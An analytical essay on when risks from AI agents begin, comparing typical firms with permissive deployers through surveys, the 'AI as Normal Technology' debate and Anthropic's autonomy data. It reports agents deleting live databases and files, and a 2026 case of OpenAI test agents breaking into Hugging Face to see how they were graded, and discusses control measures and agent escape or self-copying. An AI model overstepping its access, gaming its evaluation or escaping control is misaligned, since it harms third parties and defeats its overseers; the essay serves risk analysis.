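# Typical firms, permissive deployers and the timing of AI agent risks

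## What does it mean to ask when AI agent risks begin?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser, an email account or a payment card. Agents can do unintended damage, such as deleting the wrong files, writing to the wrong customers or spending money by mistake. People disagree about when such damage becomes a serious risk, and much of the disagreement arises because they are looking at different users.

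An observer who reads business surveys could conclude that there is time before AI agents cause harm on a large scale, since that would seem to need use on a large scale. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest edition of a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 how far their organisations had got with AI. Among respondents from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% reported that the company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share was 22%, about the same as a year earlier, and 41% reported no use of agents at all. The median answer was that large companies were running pilots and smaller ones were still experimenting. No more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single business function, including IT.

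A second observer reads in the technology press about a founder whose coding agent had access to production, the live system that customers depend on. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the founder's account of how the agent wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. This observer concludes that the risk has already arrived.

Two people can disagree about when AI agent risks begin and both have their facts right. They differ over which users matter and what would have to happen for the risk to count as having begun.

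### Agents and the people who deploy them

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A narrower 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own definition requires "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". McKinsey's survey used a simpler test, whether a system built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) can plan and carry out several steps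 of a workflow by itself.

For questions about accidents, the useful feature that definitions of an agent share is that the system chooses its own intermediate steps and those steps change something in the world. A chatbot that drafts a deletion command for a person to run would become an agent in this sense if it were connected to the command line and could run the command itself.

All seven definitions include autonomy, but the word has more than one meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces one meaning to Russell and Norvig, who say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it observes and learns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word in a more everyday sense, to mean the capacity to act without outside direction. Their scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, starts with a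 system that can act only as its principal (the person it works for) dictates. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adds that autonomy comes in degrees and depends partly on the context of deployment. Two firms can therefore run the same model but have agents with very different autonomy if only one requires approval for each change.

That makes the deployer important. A deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and decides what it may do, and is usually not the company that trained the model. Four of the deployer's choices affect the risk most.

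Access means all the systems, data, money and credentials the agent can reach, including any the deployer didn't mean it to reach, such as a password in a forgotten file.

Deployers choose how much autonomy an agent has, meaning how much it may do before it has to ask for approval. One deployer requires approval for every command, while another gives the agent a goal in the evening and checks the result the next morning.

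Supervision means that a person or a monitoring program follows what the agent does and can stop it in time. Stopping it in time is the hard part. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person who glances at the screen every few minutes can't supervise an agent working at that speed.

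Containment limits the loss once an action has gone wrong. It includes backups that the agent cannot touch, spending caps, and sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which an agent can work without affecting anything outside).

A deployer can be strict on one of these settings and lax on another, and often is. A firm might let an agent run unsupervised all night in a disposable copy of its code with no network connection. Its settings for autonomy and supervision are about as loose as they get, but the worst likely outcome is a night of wasted work. Elsewhere, an engineer might approve every command by hand while the agent runs on a laptop logged in to everything the company owns, and may no longer be reading the commands by the fortieth approval of the afternoon. PocketOS fell somewhere between these cases. By its founder's account, it had written explicit safety rules and given the agent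 a routine task in a practice environment, but authority to delete live data was within the agent's reach, and the latest backups were in the same storage volume as the data.

The mixture matters because the number of harmful events and their size multiply. As a rough calculation, a deployer's expected annual loss is its hazard rate (the expected number of harmful events per year) times the average loss per event. Autonomy and supervision mostly affect how many events occur, while access and containment mostly affect how large they are. A deployer with ten times the usual number of accidents, each causing a hundred times the usual loss, should therefore expect a thousand times the usual loss. Good containment can also offset a lot of permissiveness elsewhere.

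A permissive deployer, or tail deployer, is one whose agents have far more access or autonomy, or far less supervision, than is usual. A deployer needs to be unusual in only one of these ways to qualify. Because the definition is relative, a practice that looks reckless one year may be ordinary two years later, and some deployers will still count as permissive even if everyone becomes more careful. The label does not by itself measure danger, since a firm that leaves agents running overnight in a sandbox can be permissive without endangering anyone.

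The typical firm is the median firm by agent adoption. A few enthusiastic firms can raise the average without changing the median. That is a good reason to use the median in surveys, but it also means the median gives little information about those firms.

### What "begin" can mean

On the least demanding reading, AI agent risks begin the first time an agent, acting for a deployer who meant no harm, does real damage of any size. That has already happened, since the file deletion that Fadilpašić reported and the PocketOS incident would both qualify. It is uncertain how much earlier the true first case was, because the public learns of an incident only when somebody discloses it. PocketOS's founder chose to post his story, but a company with a legal department and nervous customers might well have kept quiet.

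A stricter reading is that the risks begin with the first serious harm, but this is undefined until someone sets a threshold for "serious". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season and months of work. That is plainly serious for the people who made the show, but it would not count if the threshold were a death or $100 million in losses. The choice of threshold can change the date by years. It may also change which deployers are likely to reach it first, since a small company with careless habits may not have access to anything worth $100 million.

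For a government or an insurer, the most important reading is the point at which expected losses become large for society as a whole. Expected losses are the frequency of harm times its severity, summed over all deployers, careful and careless. No single event marks that point, and it can come before any serious harm has occurred. For example, a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million a year, even in years when nothing goes wrong. Conversely, a freak accident at one firm may exceed whatever threshold people have set for serious harm while expected losses for society stay small.

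The answer to when AI agent risks begin may depend on whether we mean the first incident or society's total expected loss, and different groups of deployers may determine each answer. One careless firm is enough to cause a first incident. Total expected loss might depend mainly on ordinary firms, because they hold most of the world's money and data, or on a few deployers with extreme settings, and the definitions don't settle which. A reader of surveys is roughly talking about society's total, while a reader of the press is talking about first incidents and treating them as a sign of worse to come.

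### Early is not the same as permissive

The usual vocabulary for uneven adoption comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) describes diffusion as the process by which an innovation spreads through a social system over time, and sorts people into five categories by when they adopt it. *Choosing a nursing specialty*, a study of nursing students that uses these categories, gives the standard shares as 2.5% innovators, 13.5% early adopters, 34% early majority, 34% late majority and 16% laggards.

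Those percentages follow from Rogers's method and are not findings. He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided the curve at its standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Innovators are those who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date, which on a bell curve is about 2.5% of people, whatever the innovation. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many firms run agents carelessly.

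Where agents stand on the adoption curve also depends on what counts as adoption. Suppose every firm eventually adopts them. If any use counts, 59% of the smaller companies in McKinsey's sample have already adopted agents, and a firm starting now would join the late majority. If adoption means running agents at scale in the IT function, only 12% of respondents' organisations have done so, and a firm starting now would still be an early adopter.

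Neither count measures how a firm uses its agents. Rogers admits that he once overlooked this kind of detail himself. In 1954, as a doctoral student, he interviewed an Iowa farmer who described the peculiar ways in which he applied a new weed spray, and Rogers simply recorded him as an "adopter". Diffusion researchers later called what he had missed "re-invention", the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt it, and they found a good deal of it once they started to measure it. Firms can vary their use of agents far more than farmers could vary their use of weed spray, so two companies that both answer "scaling" may differ on all four choices above.

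Early users also tend to be permissive, and Rogers's work makes the reasons fairly clear. Innovators have nobody else's experience to draw on, and Rogers found that they cope with uncertainty better than later groups. Orr's (2003) review of the previous edition, *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, describes innovators as venturesome people who enjoy the cutting edge, and early adopters as judicious people who look at how the innovators fared before they decide. Someone who enjoys being first is probably more willing than most to give an agent a password and see what happens. The first users also start before anyone has listed what goes wrong, so some of their permissiveness comes from ignorance rather than temperament.

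Early adoption and permissiveness still don't always go together. In McKinsey's figures, the companies furthest along with agents are the largest ones, which usually have security departments and a lot to lose. There is no particular reason to think they are permissive. A late adopter can also be permissive. An employee of a company with no agent programme may install an agent on a work laptop without approval, which is known as shadow use, and the survey will record that company as a non-user.

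### Who the permissive deployers are

The permissive minority includes at least three groups, though writers on the subject often treat it as one. The groups differ in which models they run, what those models can access, and who could stop them.

The news stories are about startups and individuals. They mostly use a leading model through a commercial product, so the supplier can in principle monitor for problems and change the defaults. Their agents can generally reach only their own files, code and customer records. Small teams have few people to spare for checking. The television production in Tom's Hardware's report is not a software startup, but it has similar habits.

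Some hobbyists run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. No company can push a safer setting to these users' machines or cut off an agent that misbehaves. Many of them have little of value within the agent's reach beyond their own computer and accounts, though this isn't guaranteed.

AI developers that test their own systems can also fit the definition of permissive deployers above, even though they employ many of the people who know most about the dangers. Some tests require a developer to loosen the restrictions that customers will later get, because the purpose is to learn what the model can do without them. That is permissive deployment, however good the reasons. Developers also work with their newest models before anyone else has them, so a lapse in containment during these tests involves a more capable system than any startup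 could rent at the time.

None of these deployers intends harm. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem with its own timing, because attacks, unlike accidents, depend on intent, and criminals do not wait for the typical firm to finish its pilots. Misuse is relevant to the timing of accidents only where the same safeguard or model release affects both careless and malicious users.

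## What does the slow-diffusion argument say about risk?

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy as those did, over decades. A slow transformation does not have to mean that serious accidents are decades away too. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger is manageable, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with how slowly the typical firm adopts AI.

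### Four stages and the evidence for them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a developer can release a better model overnight, but a hospital may need years to work out what its staff should do differently.

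Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is slowest where errors do the most harm. For an earlier paper, they compiled about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict people's behaviour and bases decisions about them on those predictions. Examples include predicting who will commit another crime and which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because it is hard for testers to anticipate every condition under which a complicated model will be used.

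The argument's main example is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

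Outside safety-critical work, the obstacles to adoption are habit and organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul A. David's history of electrification, where productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For generative AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults within three years of their launch, so AI seems to have spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC cost far more to try, and that AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

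They conclude that slow deployment gives institutions time to notice and respond to problems, because AI does good or damage when somebody deploys it. They accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were very fast, and name the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to track.

None of this evidence is about agents. The tools on the list of 50 give a score to a person who then makes a decision, and the newest figure dates from when generative AI mostly meant chatbots. Still, the general pattern has held up reasonably well. Most of the companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey were running pilots, experimenting or not using agents at all, which is roughly what one would expect from the essay.

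### The economic case and the safety case

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. It separates two arguments that readers of the original could easily confuse. The economic argument is that better models alone will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system reliably pursue the aims its developers intended. They wrote that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

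They use "control" to mean ordinary engineering methods. A deployer can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards, give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They are sceptical about requiring a person to approve every action, because they think that either the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny or the deployer will lose business to a less safe competitor that skips the approvals.

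The guide says that the two cases "don't overlap much" and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), is such a reader. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They note that he agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried than they are about risk, and that many other people have had the same reaction.

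If the safety case rests on control, low adoption in surveys doesn't support it, because adoption figures don't measure whether the firms that have adopted agents are controlling them.

### Does a system have to prove itself first?

Slow diffusion enters the safety case through the premise that an AI system would have to perform reliably in minor settings long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce this premise in response to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws or stole in order to fetch paperclips quickly would immediately be shut down and redesigned. They call this gradual extension of trust "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

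That premise is about right for some organisations. A hospital buying a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays a large sum, hires people to connect the tool to its systems and trains its doctors. Several people could stop the purchase at any stage. A founder installing a coding agent may need nobody's permission, and can paste in the company's credentials in seconds. The premise describes how careful organisations tend to behave, but other deployers don't have to behave that way.

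The argument also assumes that an agent has only the access its deployer decides to grant. The PocketOS case fits this assumption poorly. By its founder's account, the agent that wiped the company's live data had been set to work in a practice environment, the kind of minor setting where a system is supposed to prove itself. A deployer can therefore start an agent on minor work in good faith, as recommended, and still expose important data or systems on the first day.

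Even a deployer who insists on proof that a system works may be misled. Epic's tool passed its internal tests and then failed on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are cautious. It does help explain that, but it also shows that a flawed system can reach consequential use even in one of the most cautious industries.

They also argue that the market will discipline the careless. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write, and they expect regulation to help where the market falls short. This is plausible over years. But businesses usually learn that their agents are poorly controlled when something goes wrong, and the same is often true of regulators. The example they give of an effective response is the one to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.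 New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, in time to limit later harm but too late to prevent the crash.

### The inconspicuous deployer

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged three possible exceptions to their optimism about accidents. Competition could push everyone into recklessness. A deployer could be so large that much else would fail with it, for example if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device. The third exception, which is closest to the worry about permissive deployers, is that a control failure by "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lead to catastrophe if, say, an agent escaped and copied itself.

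In the slow-diffusion argument, this counts as a misalignment risk, so the answer to it is the same as the answer to the paperclip maximizer. Part of that answer is that a system must first prove itself. That helps little here, because an inconspicuous deployer with lax habits might not ask for proof.

Another part of the argument is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true probability might turn out to be zero once we know more. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because more observation won't remove the uncertainty about it.

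Scott Alexander, a writer and doctor who worked on the forecast AI 2027, attacks this distinction in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He points out that forecasters also disagree about the probability of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a global COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. In any case, classifying the uncertainty doesn't establish when a harm would arrive if the risk were real.

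The strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the main defences should sit outside the model, in secure networks and hardened infrastructure. These defences don't depend on the deployer being careful. It matters less who let an agent escape if the systems it reaches are well protected. But other organisations have to adopt these protections first. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are often under-defended today. If institutions are slow to adopt AI because they are slow to change, they will probably be slow to adopt defences against it too.

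The exception is also narrower than it sounds, because an agent that runs on a rented commercial model normally can't copy that model. The parameters stay on the developer's servers. The agent could copy its instructions and passwords and keep running until the developer cut off its access. The scenario applies better to someone running an open-weight model, or to a developer whose agents work close to the company's own model files.

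Many possible accidents fall short of a catastrophic escape but harm more than the deployer. For example, an agent might damage another company or leak thousands of people's records without copying itself anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to accidents is liability and regulation. That answer would apply here, but it isn't a reason to expect the first such accident to come late.

### What the critics say about speed

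Alexander objects to the diffusion argument because Narayanan and Kapoor look at "the most conservative actors", whereas he thinks the most aggressive ones will set the speed of adoption. Two days before he and his colleagues began writing, the company behind the chatbot Grok released an untested update, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours producing violent abuse. Millions of people kept using it for factual questions once it was back.

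He also argues that individuals adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The September 2025 guide disputes this reading of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a product can reach hundreds of millions of people who hardly use its new abilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the vast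 majority of doctors understand the difference between such uses and letting AI make the decision, and that overlapping guardrails prevent widespread irresponsible use.

I find the guide's argument about typical users stronger, since counting everyone who has ever tried a tool doesn't measure how deeply they rely on it. But its reassurance is limited to "the vast majority" and "widespread" misuse, and a first serious accident doesn't require a majority or widespread misuse. Alexander's evidence doesn't settle the risk of such an accident either. The doctors in his figures were asking for advice, not giving software the power to act, and the aggressive adopters who matter most in his scenario are AI companies, governments and the military, not careless startups.

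Steve Newman comes closer to addressing the startups. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, he says early adopters might disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws, and then outcompete more cautious organisations. If that happened, permissive deployers would cause harm themselves and also push typical firms to adopt their habits.

Newman summarizes the position as one prediction and one choice: there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and "we" won't give in to the temptation to take humans out of the loop and skimp on safety measures. The difficulty is that thousands of deployers make this choice separately, so a forecast that most of them will choose well can be correct even if some choose very badly.

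### The capability-reliability gap

Narayanan and Kapoor put particular weight on one reason that firms hold back from agents, which they call the "capability-reliability gap". An agent may be able to do a task without doing it dependably. In 2025 they described this gap as a major barrier to useful agents, and it also slowed self-driving cars. Even in booking travel or answering customers, mistakes are serious enough that companies can't simply let agents learn on the job.

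Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the problem with co-authors in a February 2026 paper on agent reliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, they propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 95 tasks out of 100. The first always fails at the same five kinds of task, so its deployer can learn not to assign it those. The second fails unpredictably, so no task is safe to leave with it. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and reports a problem from one that deletes a folder and carries on.

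Poor reliability leads cautious firms to wait, which slows average adoption, but permissive deployers go ahead and have the accidents. If one task in 10,000 ends in a destructive mistake, a firm that gives its agent ten tasks a day and checks each before it takes effect may never suffer one. A deployer that runs 500 tasks a day unattended should expect one about every 20 days. Poor reliability thus keeps most firms out of danger but also gives the remaining ones a high accident rate, so it would be a mistake to count it only as a source of safety.

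Agents can also now run for much longer without help. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues published an examination in *AI as Normal Technology* of Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They were unimpressed by much of it. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work with little or no human help for very long periods on certain kinds of task. Deployers who are inclined to leave an agent running alone overnight therefore have one less practical reason not to.

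### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Reports of similar incidents followed. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The events revived an old disagreement between researchers who focus on alignment and those who focus on security and control from outside, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

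Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic, but write that control of AI agents "is not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest in it.

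This is a change of emphasis from the guide of a year earlier, which said that control didn't seem particularly hard. The investments they now call for include research into better methods, work to turn known techniques into usable tools, and changes inside organisations so that people use those tools. The last two are problems of innovation and adoption, the slow stages in their scheme, so a safeguard can exist in a research paper for years before the deployer who needs it most installs it.

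OpenAI is a conspicuous deployer, so the incident tests only part of their 2025 exception. It does show that agents can get out of a test environment and harm another company, even when the deployer employs many experts. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, stresses that OpenAI didn't notice for several days. The column treats an agent copying its own model elsewhere as something that could happen eventually, so the most frightening part of the exception remains untested. A small deployer would probably be slower to notice than OpenAI, though it would also run far fewer agents.

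The incident also makes classifying an escape as misalignment look less helpful. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that such words direct investigators to the model's behaviour and away from managers' decisions. This objection has force even if the agents' behaviour is a real research problem. The deployer's decisions matter a great deal for the timing of risks, because they determine whether an agent with a given flaw has a way to escape.

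### What slow average diffusion leaves open

Slow diffusion is good evidence for gradual economic effects. National output and employment are totals across all firms, so they will barely move if one firm in a thousand hands its operations to agents. Ordinary firms have to reorganise before these totals shift much, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electrification suggests that this takes a long time. A breakthrough at an AI company next month would do little to speed it up.

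Unlike these totals, the date of the first serious harm can depend on a single deployer. If one deployer can cause whatever level of damage we count as serious, the habits of the median firm don't rule that harm out. Slow diffusion may still delay it by keeping the number of exposed deployers small, but the length of the delay depends on how permissive those few are and what their agents can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as an account of "the median outcome", which is compatible with an early accident at an unusual firm.

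In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying this about deliberate misuse. They observe that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So can a careless deployer, although it can damage only what its agents happen to reach, while an attacker looks for the most damaging target.

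## How far ahead of the typical firm is the most permissive minority?

According to official survey data, the typical American business does not use AI, let alone an agent. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tabulates the results, lists the share answering yes as 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October.

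The trend is easy to misread because the bureau has twice changed its question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". On that version the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The jump to about 18% came from the broader question. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The 24.6% figure is the last we can safely compare with earlier ones.

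A yes answer covers a wide range of uses. The bureau's examples of AI included voice recognition, so a dental practice whose phone system transcribes messages could have said yes. Most firms that use AI also use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

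Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people different questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate payments platform, who are probably keener on new software than most firms.

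McKinsey's survey comes closer to our question because it covers agents specifically. The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, and most of the increase seems to have come from companies that were already experimenting with them. The share experimenting fell from 25% to 16%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. But these categories don't measure how much companies allow their agents to do. An insurer with thousands of agents that only look up policy numbers counts as scaling, while a more permissive three-person startup that has given one agent the password to its live database would probably answer that it is experimenting.

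The heaviest adopters in that survey may be among the more careful ones. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the 6% of respondents with the largest self-reported gains from AI were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. These respondents were also much more likely to say that their organisations were working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

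Goldman Sachs has published one of the few survey figures that bear on permissiveness. In August 2026 it surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. About 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) puts the share using agentic AI at only 18%, and a firm with no policy whose staff only use a chatbot faces little risk from agents. The share of small firms that have an agent and no rules for it would be more informative.

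### How long users leave an agent alone

The most detailed evidence on how much freedom people give agents comes from Anthropic, which sells one. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses two sets of the company's own records. The first comes from Claude Code, where researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot reliably link these calls into sessions, so it can see what customers' agents did at each step but not how long they ran.

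A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That percentile went from roughly 30 times the median to roughly 60 times, while nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed.

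The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If that is right, a permissive user can leave the agent alone for longer without waiting for a better model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it earns more when customers delegate more. Long turns are also an imperfect sign of danger, since the agent may be in a sandbox. The timings cover only interactive sessions, which would leave out unattended agents started by scripts.

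Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

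This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually trusting from the start. We also don't know whether anybody was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

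The overall figures for agents built by customers are reassuring, but they are not enough to assess the tail. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and found that it tended to see human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, and we can't work out from the separate percentages how many of them also had no safeguard and no person involved. The researchers also grouped similar actions and dropped any group that too few customers shared, so the most unusual uses would not appear in the results.

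### Why the median can stand still

The median can easily stay the same while the extreme moves. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 firms let agents work unattended for one hour a week, and the other ten allow 20 hours. The median is one hour and the average is 1.19 hours. A year later, the ten allow 40 hours and the rest haven't changed. The median is still one hour because it depends only on the firms in the middle. The average has risen to 1.39 hours, but it would have risen by the same amount if every firm had added 12 minutes a week, so the average alone doesn't show which of these happened.

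The average can fall even while the extreme grows. If another 1,000 firms now start using agents for half an hour a week each, the average drops to about 0.95 hours, below where it began. The average for the top 1% can mislead in the same way. The ten heavy users were the whole top 1% but are now half of it, so its average falls from 40 hours to about 20, although none of them has become more careful. Something like this may have happened in Claude Code, where the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026 as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests this as one reason, and adds that people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

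The number of accidents depends more on how many extreme deployers there are than on their share of all firms. Ten firms that leave agents unsupervised for 40 hours a week should have the same number of accidents whether there are 1,000 other firms or a million.

Spending data show a similar pattern among real firms. Inc. Russia reports that the median firm among more than 85,000 tracked by Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than a dollar more than in September. Among the 1% of firms that spent the most, the median was $10,200 per employee, up 9% in a month. That increase, about $840, was around 50 times what the typical firm spent per employee. Overall corporate spending on AI rose by only 1.65%, which largely hid the faster growth among the top spenders. High spending does not necessarily mean permissive deployment, since a firm can spend a lot on agents and still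 supervise them closely.

### When extreme delegation is careful

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak, and that he was the only engineer supervising them. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, roughly what a firm in Ramp's top 1% spends on 16 employees in a month.

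Since Sumner couldn't check every line, he concentrated on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the workflow on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, two other copies of Claude reviewed each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that stage none of it worked. The agents then kept fixing the code until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and he merged the new code into the project before he was confident enough to release it.

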